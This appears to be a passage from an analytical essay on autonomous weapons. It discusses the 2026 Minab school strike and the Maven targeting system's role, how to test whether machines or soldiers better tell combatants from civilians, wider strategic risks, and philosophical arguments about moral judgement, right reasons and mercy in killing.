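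### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). Other counts are somewhat higher.

The main official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A State Department official told CNN that the Trump administration did not consider the report credible. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission also concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the naval base next door. They could still have been mistaken about what the building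 was.

The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late October, so the available information about the decisions inside the US military comes from press reports, most of them based on unnamed officials.

Those reports largely agree that the target data were out of date. The building had been part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard until a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Central Command officers created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American coverage by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that an American analyst had noticed the changes to the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before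 deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN's sources, adds that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence.

Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that ordinary human error was more likely. By the autumn, Bloomberg was reporting that the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform Palantir builds for the US military, had played a larger part. According to a summary of that investigation in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven listed it among its recommended targets, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. 凤凰网 reports that some of them had expected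 Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

These accounts may all be true. Software can work as its maker intended and still pass a false record to people who wrongly assume the software has checked it. In that case neither "software fault" nor "human error" describes the mistake well, because it lies in what each part of the organisation expected the others to do.

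David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October he believed a person had made the final decision. If so, human approval did not prevent the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. More time with the same record would not have helped them. Civilian-harm specialists might have asked for new photographs, but Bloomberg's sources said these specialists never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Livingstone, citing *Politico*, reports that Central Command's civilian casualty team had recently shrunk from ten people to one.

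Minab is good evidence that a person at the end of the targeting process can miss an error made at the beginning. An analyst with no part in the strike had caught the error years earlier. But Maven recommends targets and does not attack them, so the case is little evidence of how an autonomous weapon would compare with soldiers. It also doesn't provide an error rate. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Without a count of how many of those strikes hit the wrong people or buildings, and a similar count for earlier wars, nobody can tell whether targeting was more or less accurate with Maven than without it.

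### What a fair test would have to measure

No published trial appears to have compared how well autonomous weapons and soldiers tell combatants from civilians. The closest public figures are for object recognition. Livingstone writes that human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, or below 30 per cent in bad conditions, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. The Kyiv Independent, also citing Bloomberg, describes the task more narrowly, as identifying a tank. In 2021 an American general said that an experimental Air Force system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 per cent.

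These figures are too old to describe current systems, and better scores on the same task would still leave the main question open. A test of distinction would need scenes with armed policemen, farmers with tools and men with their hands half raised, and the organisers would have to know the true status of everyone in each scene.

Such a test would have to report the rate of missed fighters separately from the rate of civilians mistaken for fighters, because a single accuracy figure can hide many civilian deaths. Suppose a district contains 10 fighters and 990 civilians, and a weapon classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It will attack about 10 fighters and about 10 civilians. A second weapon that missed half the fighters but misclassified only one civilian in a thousand would attack about one civilian. It would be much better under the rule of distinction, but its overall accuracy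 would be only slightly higher, at about 99.4 per cent.

Rare errors also take many trials to measure. If a weapon makes no mistakes in a series of independent encounters, the highest error rate consistent with that record, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of encounters. Testers would therefore need about 3,000 encounters without an error to show that the weapon misclassifies fewer than one civilian in a thousand, and another 3,000 for each setting that differs enough to affect the error rate, such as a city instead of a desert, or night instead of day.

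A fair comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons requires giving the soldiers the same equipment. If a weapon with thermal cameras outperforms infantry relying on their eyes, the cameras may explain the difference, and the army could give them to the infantry. Testers would have to compare at least soldiers with the same sensors and AI advice, the weapon with a person who can veto its attacks, and the weapon alone. They would also have to measure the effects of each decision because, as Heller notes, sparing civilians requires both telling them apart from combatants and shooting combatants without hitting anyone else. A weapon that is slightly worse at recognising combatants could kill fewer civilians if it aims much better.

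Realism is the hardest requirement for a trial to meet, and it affects soldiers and weapons differently. Heller notes that psychologists cannot expose their test subjects to lethal danger, so soldiers in a trial will be calmer than soldiers in battle and will probably do better. The weapon needs to face opponents who have studied it and are trying to fool it, and a trial without them will overstate how well it performs.

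An army could avoid some of these problems by running the software during real operations without letting it fire. Soldiers would make every decision, and the software would record what it would have attacked. Both would be tested against the same enemy in the same conditions, and the soldiers' fear would be real. It would be hard to find out which decision was right, because when soldiers let someone go whom the software would have attacked, he usually walks away and nobody learns whether he was a combatant.

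## Consequences of removing humans that greater accuracy would not cure

An autonomous weapon that never hit the wrong person could still leave more people dead if it made governments more willing to fight. In *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) distinguish the narrow consequences of such weapons, which occur on the battlefield and are mainly who dies in each attack, from the wide ones. Wide consequences include how often wars start, how far they spread and whether nuclear deterrence holds. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticize supporters of the weapons for usually counting only the narrow consequences and assuming that everything else would stay the same.

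Autonomous weapons that kill fewer civilians per attack can still kill more in total if they lead governments to attack more often. Suppose soldiers carry out 10 attacks in a year and kill 5 civilians in each, for a total of 50. Autonomous weapons would kill only 2 per attack, but because they are cheap and put no soldiers at risk, the government orders 40 attacks, and 80 civilians die. If a weapon cuts civilian deaths per attack to a fraction *f* of what they were, the total rises once the number of attacks grows by a factor of more than 1/*f*, which is 2.5 in this example. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) makes the same point about wars, arguing that an increase in their number can outweigh a reduction in the casualties in each.

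The extra attacks might instead replace shelling that would have killed more people, or end the war sooner. And if a weapon killed no civilians, using it more often would not add to the civilians killed directly. Anyone making the argument would then have to count dead soldiers, and civilians who die when the enemy hits back. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that the wide harms outweigh the lives saved, but they estimate neither, so their conclusion depends on how convincing their account is of how those harms would arise.

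### Cheaper wars

The most familiar mechanism is domestic politics. When soldiers die, voters object and legislators question the government. If machines do the fighting, fewer soldiers die, so legislators have less reason to intervene and leaders find it easier to use force. Austria told the CCW in 2014 that risking soldiers' lives "makes States think twice whether to engage in armed conflict".

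Amoroso and Tamburrini cite 2013, when the American and British governments dropped plans to attack Syria, apparently because the public and legislators disapproved. But President Obama had already ruled out ground troops, so people were opposing an operation that would have endangered few of their own soldiers. The case shows that public opinion can restrain a democratic government, but not that fear of casualties is the reason.

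RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* used a game-theoretic model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It identified three ways autonomous weapons could make war more likely: they might improve the prospects of success, lower the economic costs of fighting and increase its political benefits. The research also found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention, which is evidence against the political effect, at least in Russia.

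Using force more often is not always worse. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who opposes banning autonomous weapons, expects them to make American presidents more willing to intervene for humanitarian reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that international law still prohibits such interventions when a state acts on its own initiative, so more of them would mean more violations.

Remotely piloted drones already keep soldiers out of danger, even though a person decides on every strike. Requiring human approval therefore does little to restore the political pressure against war that comes from risking soldiers' lives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) explains that the need for human operators and vulnerability to jamming limit how many remote-controlled weapons a state can use, and that autonomous weapons could escape both limits. Requiring a person to approve each strike would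 again limit the number a state can use, because operators are scarce, but a cap on the number of weapons would do this more directly.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* proposes, among other remedies, requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield. This would restore the prospect of losing soldiers as a deterrent to war, but only by deliberately keeping soldiers in danger. Requiring a legislature to vote before the weapons are used would be a less brutal check, although legislators might still approve a war more readily if none of their own side would die.

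### Exchanges too fast to stop

Suppose two countries post armed robots along a disputed border and program them to return fire. One robot fires by mistake, the robots opposite fire back, and within seconds both lines are shooting. The fighting can then continue without further mistakes, because each robot is correctly attacking a machine that is attacking it. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) uses a similar example, in which border patrol systems accidentally fire on one another and leaders then decide to start or escalate a war. As *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) points out, the more military decisions armies automate, the harder it is for people to step in and prevent escalation.

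The evidence for this mechanism consists mostly of scenarios. The Patriot accidents of 2003 show that an automated system can contribute to a mistaken attack before its crew corrects the error, but they did not set off wider fighting. Robots may also lower the stakes, since a government can overlook the loss of a machine more easily than the deaths of ten border guards. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), autonomous systems might narrow the military gap between nuclear powers and so reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons. But autonomous cyber software might also "stumble into" an adversary's strategic military networks during a crisis and provoke the adversary to escalate.

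A person who had to approve every shot could stop the exchange at the border, unless he simply approved them all. Other rules could also stop it, such as barring the robots from firing across the border or making them cease fire after a few shots until an officer renewed their permission. These rules let the machines decide individual shots but leave people the decisions that would widen the fighting, and they also suit missile defence.

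Some autonomous systems could threaten stability without attacking anyone. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter a first strike because an enemy cannot find them. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe unmanned underwater vehicles that could follow these submarines and so weaken deterrence. The vehicles would have to operate autonomously, because remote-control signals travel poorly in salt water. A rule about who may authorise killing would not apply to them, so states would need to limit their use directly.

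### One fault in every weapon

Weapons that run the same software will all make the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions, whereas soldiers often make mistakes one at a time. An intruder who finds a way into one of these weapons may also be able to get into all the others.

If 1,000 soldiers each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of unlawfully killing a civilian on any given day, they would kill one civilian a day on average, and a day with ten or more such deaths would come about once in 25,000 years. If 1,000 weapons replaced them, each half as likely to kill a civilian, the average would fall to one death every two days. But if the weapons' failures all came from one shared flaw that affected every weapon on one day in 2,000, they would kill 1,000 civilians in a single day about once every five and a half years.

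Someone who cares only about the average number of deaths should still prefer the weapons. Anyone who objects has to explain why a concentrated disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over years. One reason is that it leaves no time to learn from the first mistake, and another is that a thousand sudden deaths could start a war, especially if they happened across a border. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes a smaller version of this danger, in which a third party hacks one side's autonomous system during a limited war and uses it to attack targets that side had been leaving alone.

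The contrast with soldiers is weaker in practice, because soldiers also share orders and data. At Minab, an outdated record misled people in several parts of the same organisation. Engineers who find a flaw in shared software can also correct it in every weapon at once, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers.

Human approval of each strike would contain a shared fault only if the reviewers had information that did not come from the faulty software. An intruder who controls what the reviewers see could show them an enemy convoy where there is a line of refugees. An army could also limit how far an error spreads without requiring a person to judge every target. For example, it could try new software on a few weapons first, use different software in different units, and keep a shut-off that works separately from the rest of the system. It could also limit how many strikes a weapon may carry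 out before a person has to renew its authority.

### Killing as a routine

Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) that some of the most destructive killing in history was calm and systematic, and that autonomous weapons make this kind more likely. People who expect machines to behave better than soldiers are usually thinking of crimes of anger and fear instead. Renic and Schwarz claim that similar processes operate in autonomous weapons and genocide, but to very different degrees, and they do not equate the two.

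Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three processes that weaken ordinary inhibitions against violence. Under authorisation, people leave moral responsibility to whoever gave the order. Routinisation divides the work into repeated tasks, so people have fewer occasions to ask whether they should be doing it. Dehumanisation excludes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply. Renic and Schwarz argue that operators of autonomous weapons defer to the machine as they would to a superior, concentrate on following the procedure, and treat targets as patterns in data.

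Their examples include Vietnam, where American commanders measured success by counting enemy dead. This encouraged soldiers to kill as many suspected enemies as possible and to treat almost anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes as a suspect. In the later American drone programme, officials first justified strikes as attacks on confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but standards slipped as the strikes became routine. After his presidency, Barack Obama said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms.

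People decided to kill in all of these cases, so the history is good evidence that a system can corrupt human judgement. It gives little reason to think that requiring a person to approve a machine's targets will prevent this. An officer who approves a target every 45 seconds is himself an example of routinisation. Renic and Schwarz add in a note that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly at the policy level, while many accounts of the strikes themselves describe intimacy and psychological strain. Someone who has watched a particular person may feel a restraint that officials working from lists do not.

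Greater accuracy would remove part of this problem. A weapon that attacked only lawful targets could not act on a category as crude as "everyone in black pyjamas". But its owners could still come to kill more lawful targets than necessary, and they could widen the category where the law is vague, for example about which civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. The remedy is for people to define the categories carefully and review doubtful cases slowly enough to think about each person who might be killed. People who had to approve every strike at high speed would not have time to do this.

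### Soldiers who might refuse

A ruler who wants to massacre protesters needs soldiers to do it, and they may refuse or turn on him. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite a Human Rights Watch warning that autonomous weapons would free rulers from having to fear this. They also quote the international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who notes that programmed robots would never abandon a ruthless leader's cause, as soldiers might.

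Better accuracy could make autonomous weapons more dangerous in a dictator's hands, because a weapon that can pick the organisers out of a crowd is more useful to a dictator than one that fires at random. Software that follows the law would protect people only until someone who controlled it changed the rules.

Soldiers have often obeyed orders to attack civilians, and one refusal rarely stops an operation if the people in charge can find someone else. At My Lai in 1968, a few American soldiers refused to shoot Vietnamese villagers, but others obeyed and killed hundreds. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and the troops went in under other officers.

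Nevertheless, a ruler who expects his troops to defect may never order a massacre, so the historical record understates how many massacres the possibility of refusal may prevent. Soldiers can also use their independence to overthrow elected governments or commit atrocities against orders. Replacing them with machines would remove those dangers along with the possibility of refusal, so the overall effect depends on who controls the government.

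Requiring a person to approve every strike would be a weak protection against a tyrant. Ten loyal operators, each giving 80 approvals an hour, could authorise 800 killings in that time. Having to rely on many people restrains a ruler, especially if they have ties to the population he wants to attack. Limiting how many weapons one operator may control, or banning their use in policing, would come closer to preserving that restraint, but a ruler willing to massacre his citizens would probably ignore both rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest a treaty or a UN Security Council resolution to keep the weapons from such rulers. This could slow purchases from abroad, but would do less to stop a regime from building its own.

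In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky defend a different freedom, that of sparing someone a soldier may lawfully kill. Their example is George Orwell, who in the Spanish Civil War chose not to shoot an enemy soldier running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. They argue that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, which leaves soldiers and commanders free to hold their fire. Once an autonomous weapon has replaced the soldier, nobody can change their mind at the last moment. They say this is a reason for human control whether or not machines outperform people.

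They call their argument non-instrumental because they value the choice itself as part of human dignity. But they also predict that autonomous weapons could attack every lawful target, at every opportunity, with as much force as the law allows. Soldiers like the one Orwell spared would then die, and a more accurate weapon would kill more of them.

No one knows how often soldiers spare people in this way. Orwell's story is one of several collected by the philosopher Michael Walzer, but these stories show only that such restraint happens. A machine also doesn't have to attack everyone it lawfully can. A commander could instruct it to ignore soldiers who are running away, or to attack only those who are firing. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that weapons built to hold back would weaken their argument, although they see few signs that states plan to build them. They also accept that a large enough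 reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument.

The prediction about consequences therefore supports restrictive instructions, while the value of choice supports involving a person in each strike. Shany and Shereshevsky think a soldier who usually defers to an AI's recommendations still has a choice as long as he can override them. That ability may preserve the possibility of mercy, but it would do little to restrain a ruler who had selected the soldier for his loyalty.

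### Control by type of weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini do not base a general requirement for human approval on wide consequences. They concede that restrictions short of a ban might offset the threats to stability, and that purely defensive weapons may not threaten it. They give priority to duties and rights whenever people are potential targets, and consider wide consequences only where no such duty or right is at stake.

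The scheme sets different requirements for different weapons. A person should approve each shot by a border sentry gun, because there is enough time. The operator of a missile that searches for its own target after launch should set the area, time and type of target in advance and be able to call off the attack. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, may fire without approval in areas that officers have chosen. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, later proposed strict control as the default, with exceptions only where states agree on them for particular weapons and uses. They justify the default partly by uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave. That uncertainty is a better reason for broad human control than any single mechanism, because limits on numbers, speed and use work only if someone knows in advance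 which limits are needed.

Outsiders can check limits on the number of weapons more easily than requirements for human control. South Korea's Super aEgis II sentry gun can wait for an operator's command or fire without one, depending on its mode. An inspector can count the guns but may be unable to tell which mode they will be in during a war.

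## Killing for the right reasons and being able to refrain

Limits on the number, speed and range of autonomous weapons address the harm they might do, but not the objection that using them would be wrong even if they killed only lawful targets and started no extra wars. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser tried to defend such an objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) explains that they wanted an objection that better engineering could not remove and that would not count equally against driverless cars, which most people welcome.

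Their codifiability argument is about whether machines can make moral judgements at all, and their right-reasons argument is about what is missing from a killing even when the machine judges faultlessly.

### Moral judgement without rules

The codifiability argument runs as follows.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify that judgement, meaning reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
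2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. So machines cannot exercise it.

The first premise reflects the idea that programmers give a computer step-by-step instructions. For the second, Purves and his co-authors drew on the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks the same fact can count for an action in one situation and against it in another. For example, the fact that an enemy soldier is running may be a reason to let him go if he is leaving the battle, or a reason to shoot if he is heading for a machine gun.

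If the codifiability argument is sound, a machine will sometimes make moral mistakes even when it knows all the facts. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, distinguish these from empirical mistakes, such as taking a camera for a gun, and practical ones, such as firing a moment too late. They accept that machines could make far fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. The codifiability argument gives no reason to prefer the soldier, because it identifies a source of error that engineers can't remove but doesn't show that this source must outweigh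 all the others.

Purves and his co-authors thought their claims, if correct, would "hold in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Language models have made their first premise hard to accept as they stated it. Developers train these models on large amounts of text and then adjust them using ratings of their answers. Some developers also write principles to guide the training, but nobody writes an exhaustive moral code for the models to follow. Philosophical Disquisitions had already suggested in 2015 that machines might get around the codifiability problem by learning from sample cases.

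A defender could reply that a trained model is still a program, so its billions of numerical settings are a kind of code. But this changes what "codify" means. If it means stating principles that people could write down, the first premise looks false, because software can now answer moral questions without such a list. If it means carrying out any computation at all, the first premise is true, but McDowell's remark no longer supports the second. He was writing about rules that a thoughtful person might draw up, which leaves open whether some vast computation could match that person's verdicts. The argument needs both premises to be true in the same sense of "codify", and no sense seems to make both plausible.

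This shows only that the argument fails to rule out language models making good moral judgements, not that they do make them. How often they err is an empirical question, but it is hard to settle for war because people don't agree on what is proportionate.

Some philosophers doubt that a model's answers, however good, are moral judgements. Martin Peterson, interviewed by Texas A&M University (2025), accepts that AI can reach the same decisions as people, but says "the causal history of those decisions differs in important ways". He thinks AI lacks free will and cannot be responsible for what it does. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, argues that a system trained to predict human moral verdicts isn't making moral judgements of its own. Someone who judges morally can step back from any of their goals and ask whether it is right to pursue it. A system that only predicts what people would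 say cannot do this with its own goal. Sparks adds that it would also preserve the moral mistakes of the people it learned from. For example, a weapon trained on strikes that military lawyers approved would repeat those lawyers' mistakes.

Sparks doesn't rule out machines that make real moral judgements, but thinks nobody yet knows how to build them. The worry about repeated mistakes concerns results. But the doubts about causal history and reflection would remain even if a model always agreed with the wisest human judge, so they belong with the right-reasons argument.

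### The sociopath and the racist

The right-reasons argument is meant to hold even if the machine makes no mistakes. Purves and his colleagues state its central claim: "Because AI cannot act for reasons, it cannot act for the right reasons." On one theory, people act for a reason when a desire and a belief together lead them to act. For example, a soldier wants to protect a village, believes that shooting the gunner will do so, and shoots. On another theory, people act for a reason when they treat some fact as counting in favour of what they do. Skerker and colleagues think that, on the most plausible theories, acting for a reason requires mental states that probably depend on consciousness, and they do not expect AI to be conscious soon.

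Purves and colleagues use two imaginary soldiers to show why this should matter. Both fight for a country defending itself against an invasion, and both kill only lawful targets. The first is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in killing but doesn't see other people's suffering as a reason against doing anything. The second is a racist who enlists because he hates the invaders' ethnic group and the war lets him kill its members without punishment.

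Many people would be uneasy about sending either man, even though a decent soldier in his place would have shot the same people. The racist has a bad reason for killing, and his case is meant to persuade us that a soldier's reasons matter even when he breaks no rule. The sociopath lacks a good reason, and an autonomous weapon resembles him in this respect.

The argument has roots in the just war tradition, which requires a state to go to war with the right intention. A government with a just cause must fight for that cause, not use it as a pretext for seizing an oilfield. Augustine and Aquinas also cared about the individual soldier's state of mind. Purves and his co-authors argue that if intentions matter when a state starts a war, they also matter in the acts of killing that make up the war.

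This argument also draws on the theory of moral worth. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because honesty is good for business does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. Julia Markovits holds that an action has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. By that standard, an autonomous weapon could always do the right thing without its actions ever having moral worth.

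Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, thinks our unease about the sociopath is misleading. We know that a real sociopath would probably commit an atrocity sooner or later, and it is hard to set this aside even when the example says he won't. Zając also argues that if the army sent him home, either the defence would be weaker or somebody else would have to go, perhaps an idealist whose life and character the war would put at risk. He suggests that the man's inner life troubles us, not his actions, so the most we could tell him is to carry on but "just feel differently about it".

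Purves and his co-authors accept that some sociopaths will always get into armies. They think a state policy of sending large numbers of them is different, and fielding autonomous weapons would also be a policy. They make a similar point about a government that deliberately deployed racist soldiers, because the state would then be endorsing the racism. This explains well what is wrong with such a government, but it doesn't apply as easily to machines. A government that fields autonomous weapons may have no hatred to endorse, and may even choose the weapons because they feel no hatred.

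### Whether reasons affect permission

Nobody deserves praise for an action that lacks moral worth, but the action isn't necessarily wrong. The right-reasons argument therefore works only if an agent's reasons affect whether the act is permissible, or at least how good it is.

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon both deny that intentions generally affect permissibility. Thomson imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the bombs will kill some civilians nearby. It would be odd to tell him to examine his intentions when he needs to know about the factory and the civilians. For Scanlon, the reasons someone acts on usually bear on how we should judge the person, not on whether the act was permissible. On this view, the racist kills permissibly, though his motive shows that he is a bad man.

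Other philosophers give motives more importance. Thomas Hurka holds that a virtuous motive is good in itself, so an act done from such a motive is better than the same act done without it, though the motive doesn't make the act right. Michael Slote goes further and holds that an act is right only if its motive is virtuous.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes a related division in the ethics of killing. Writers in one tradition, which goes back to Aquinas, judge a killing by the killer's intentions. Those in the other judge it by whether the target is liable to attack because he is responsible for a threat. If only the target's liability matters, it makes no difference that an autonomous weapon has no reasons for attacking him.

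The strongest argument that intentions matter is that they partly determine what someone is doing. Sparks points out that the same chess move might be a blunder, a kindness to a child or an attempt to hustle an opponent. Similarly, one could say that the racist is murdering people he hates while the decent soldier beside him is defending his country. But the hustler's move is still legal, and describing the racist's shot differently doesn't settle whether he was permitted to fire it.

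The analogy with the decision to go to war is also weaker than it looks. Zając observes that a humanitarian intervention and a geopolitical show of force usually unfold differently, because governments that want different things make different choices. A sniper who shoots a war criminal about to hurt a civilian brings about the same result whether he acts from cruelty or mercy. So a requirement of right intention can make sense for whole wars, where intentions help predict how governments will behave, without applying to single shots.

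Hurka's view is compatible with a modest version of the right-reasons argument, in which a killing done for the right reasons is better than an otherwise identical killing done for no reason. That is enough for Purves and his co-authors, who claim only a pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons. But the modest version favors human soldiers over autonomous weapons only if the soldiers do kill for the right reasons.

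Skerker and colleagues, two of whom were among the argument's original proponents, concede that the argument "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, concludes that a machine incapable of acting for wrong reasons is morally preferable to regular troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. Only ideal troops would be better than the machine in this respect, and the machine might still save more lives than they would.

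Young's conclusion depends on how bad the two defects are. Suppose killing for a wrong reason is *k* times as bad as killing for no reason, and killing for the right reason has neither defect. If soldiers always kill for either a right reason or a wrong one, they do better than machines as long as fewer than 1/*k* of their killings are for wrong reasons. That threshold is one in five if killing from hatred is five times as bad as killing for no reason, and one in fifty if it is fifty times as bad. Nobody has measured how often soldiers kill for wrong reasons, and philosophers have no agreed value for *k*.

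Many soldiers also fit neither description. They fire because someone ordered them to, they are frightened or their friends are in danger. Zając lists adventure, glory, a livelihood and family tradition among the reasons people join armies, and thinks a strict standard of motive would disqualify most soldiers on the just side of any war. A defender could say that soldiers need only be capable of acting for moral reasons, even if they often don't. But that changes the requirement from killing for the right reason to being able to respond to a reason not to kill.

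### The commander's reasons

The person who deploys an autonomous weapon has reasons for doing so. Heller argues that such weapons only carry out targeting rules, so the decision to kill belongs to the humans who determined what kinds of people and objects to attack. According to *A case for "killer robots"*, the philosopher Susanne Burri similarly argues that the weapon doesn't need sophisticated moral reasoning if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible.

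Leveringhaus separates the choice to attack enemy combatants from the choice of which combatant to attack. A programmer called Tam decides that a weapon will attack enemy combatants. The weapon then attacks one combatant and not the two others nearby, and Tam may never know why. Leveringhaus doesn't find this especially troubling, because an artilleryman who shells an enemy position doesn't choose which of the combatants there will be killed either.

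This reply works when the facts that justify the killing are settled before launch. If a commander sends a weapon after an enemy submarine, everyone aboard is probably a lawful target, and the commander's reason for sinking it applies to them all. The reply is weaker for a weapon that spends a week searching a town, because the facts can change after launch. The weapon may respond correctly to the changes, but no person has weighed them. The right-reasons argument is therefore most persuasive against weapons with broad instructions, long missions and changing surroundings.

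Skerker and colleagues don't think the commander's reasons are enough. They argue that people who become soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to enemies who can understand the gravity of taking a life. A missile officer on a submarine can consider that gravity, though he never sees his victims. An officer who deploys an autonomous weapon passes the killing to something that can't, which they compare to sending trained dogs or children to fight. Their argument relies on the disputed doctrine that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other. They also assume that the officer has handed over the killing, but on Heller's account he has merely killed with a complicated tool. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, recognises that his own objection also depends on whether the robot or the person who sends it does the killing.

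Requiring a person to approve each killing doesn't ensure that the person acts for the right reasons. An officer who approves a target every 45 seconds may know almost nothing about each person targeted. He approves each killing because the machine recommended it. If the right-reasons argument is correct, the officer has to know the facts that justify the killing and act because of them.

### Mines, missiles and the meaning of choice

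Landmines and cruise missiles also have no reasons for killing anyone, so an objection to autonomous weapons based only on their lack of reasons would apply to nearly every other weapon. Purves and colleagues answer that only autonomous weapons choose whom to kill, and that their purpose is "precisely to make decisions about who should live or die". A person chooses a missile's target, and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. Driverless cars may face such life-or-death decisions in an emergency, but nobody builds them for that purpose.

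Awkwardly, this objection would apply to a mine fitted with sensors so that it exploded only under enemy soldiers, because that mine would select its victims, but not to an ordinary mine. Purves and his co-authors accept this, but reply that the ordinary mine faces a different and serious objection, since it kills civilians and soldiers alike, so the new mine could still be a moral improvement. Their position is consistent, but it means the objection can count against a change that almost everyone would want to make.

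A reviewer posed a dilemma to Skerker and colleagues. If a weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is only a tool, and the person using it does the killing. If it can follow them, it must understand the value of human life, which makes it the kind of agent that can have reasons. Skerker and colleagues reply that a weapon that doesn't understand the rules could still follow them as well as soldiers do, because it would make fewer empirical and practical mistakes.

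That answers the dilemma, since software often selects things without understanding them, as a spam filter does when it blocks messages. But the example also shows that "choosing" can involve very little. If an autonomous weapon chooses its victims only in the way that a spam filter chooses messages, it seems closer to a mine with a very good sensor than to a soldier without a conscience. The right-reasons argument works only if the weapon's choice is substantial enough to displace the commander's, but not so substantial that the weapon has reasons of its own. Its proponents haven't shown convincingly that selecting targets by software meets both conditions.

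### Choosing not to kill

Leveringhaus's own objection to autonomous weapons rests on soldiers' ability to refrain from killing, not on their reasons for killing. Like Shany and Shereshevsky, he is troubled that nobody remains at the point of attack to change the decision. He thinks killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, particularly since many combatants who die have done nothing more than be in the wrong place. He doesn't claim that enemy soldiers have a right to be spared.

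The philosopher Peter Asaro goes further and claims that the law of war requires combatants to apply "compassion and judgement". Heller answers that sparing a lawful target is optional, and he seems to be right about the law. His answer doesn't affect Leveringhaus's claim, because Leveringhaus agrees that it is optional.

The ability to refrain also matters less in some kinds of warfare than in others. Heller notes that there is little opportunity for compassion when a bomber crew is 25,000 feet up or a rocket's target is 50 miles away. Leveringhaus replies that the crew still has to press the button, but he accepts that a supervisor may have almost no chance to override a fast weapon. He concludes that many existing weapons are more troubling than people assume, not that autonomous ones are harmless.

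Compassion doesn't prevent most civilian deaths either, according to Heller, because most of them are mistakes. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He also argues that mercy towards combatants is too rare to matter much, since nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it. The figure behind this claim is the share of soldiers who shot at the enemy in the Vietnam War. It doesn't show how many aimed to kill, or why the others didn't shoot.

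Heller's more important objection is that sparing an enemy can make a war worse. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German wandering in the open and enjoying the spring weather. They argued about whether to shoot him and decided to frighten him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. The soldiers also couldn't know whether the German would go on to kill prisoners or civilians. Heller adds that if enough soldiers acted as they did, their side would lose, which would be good only if their side was the aggressor.

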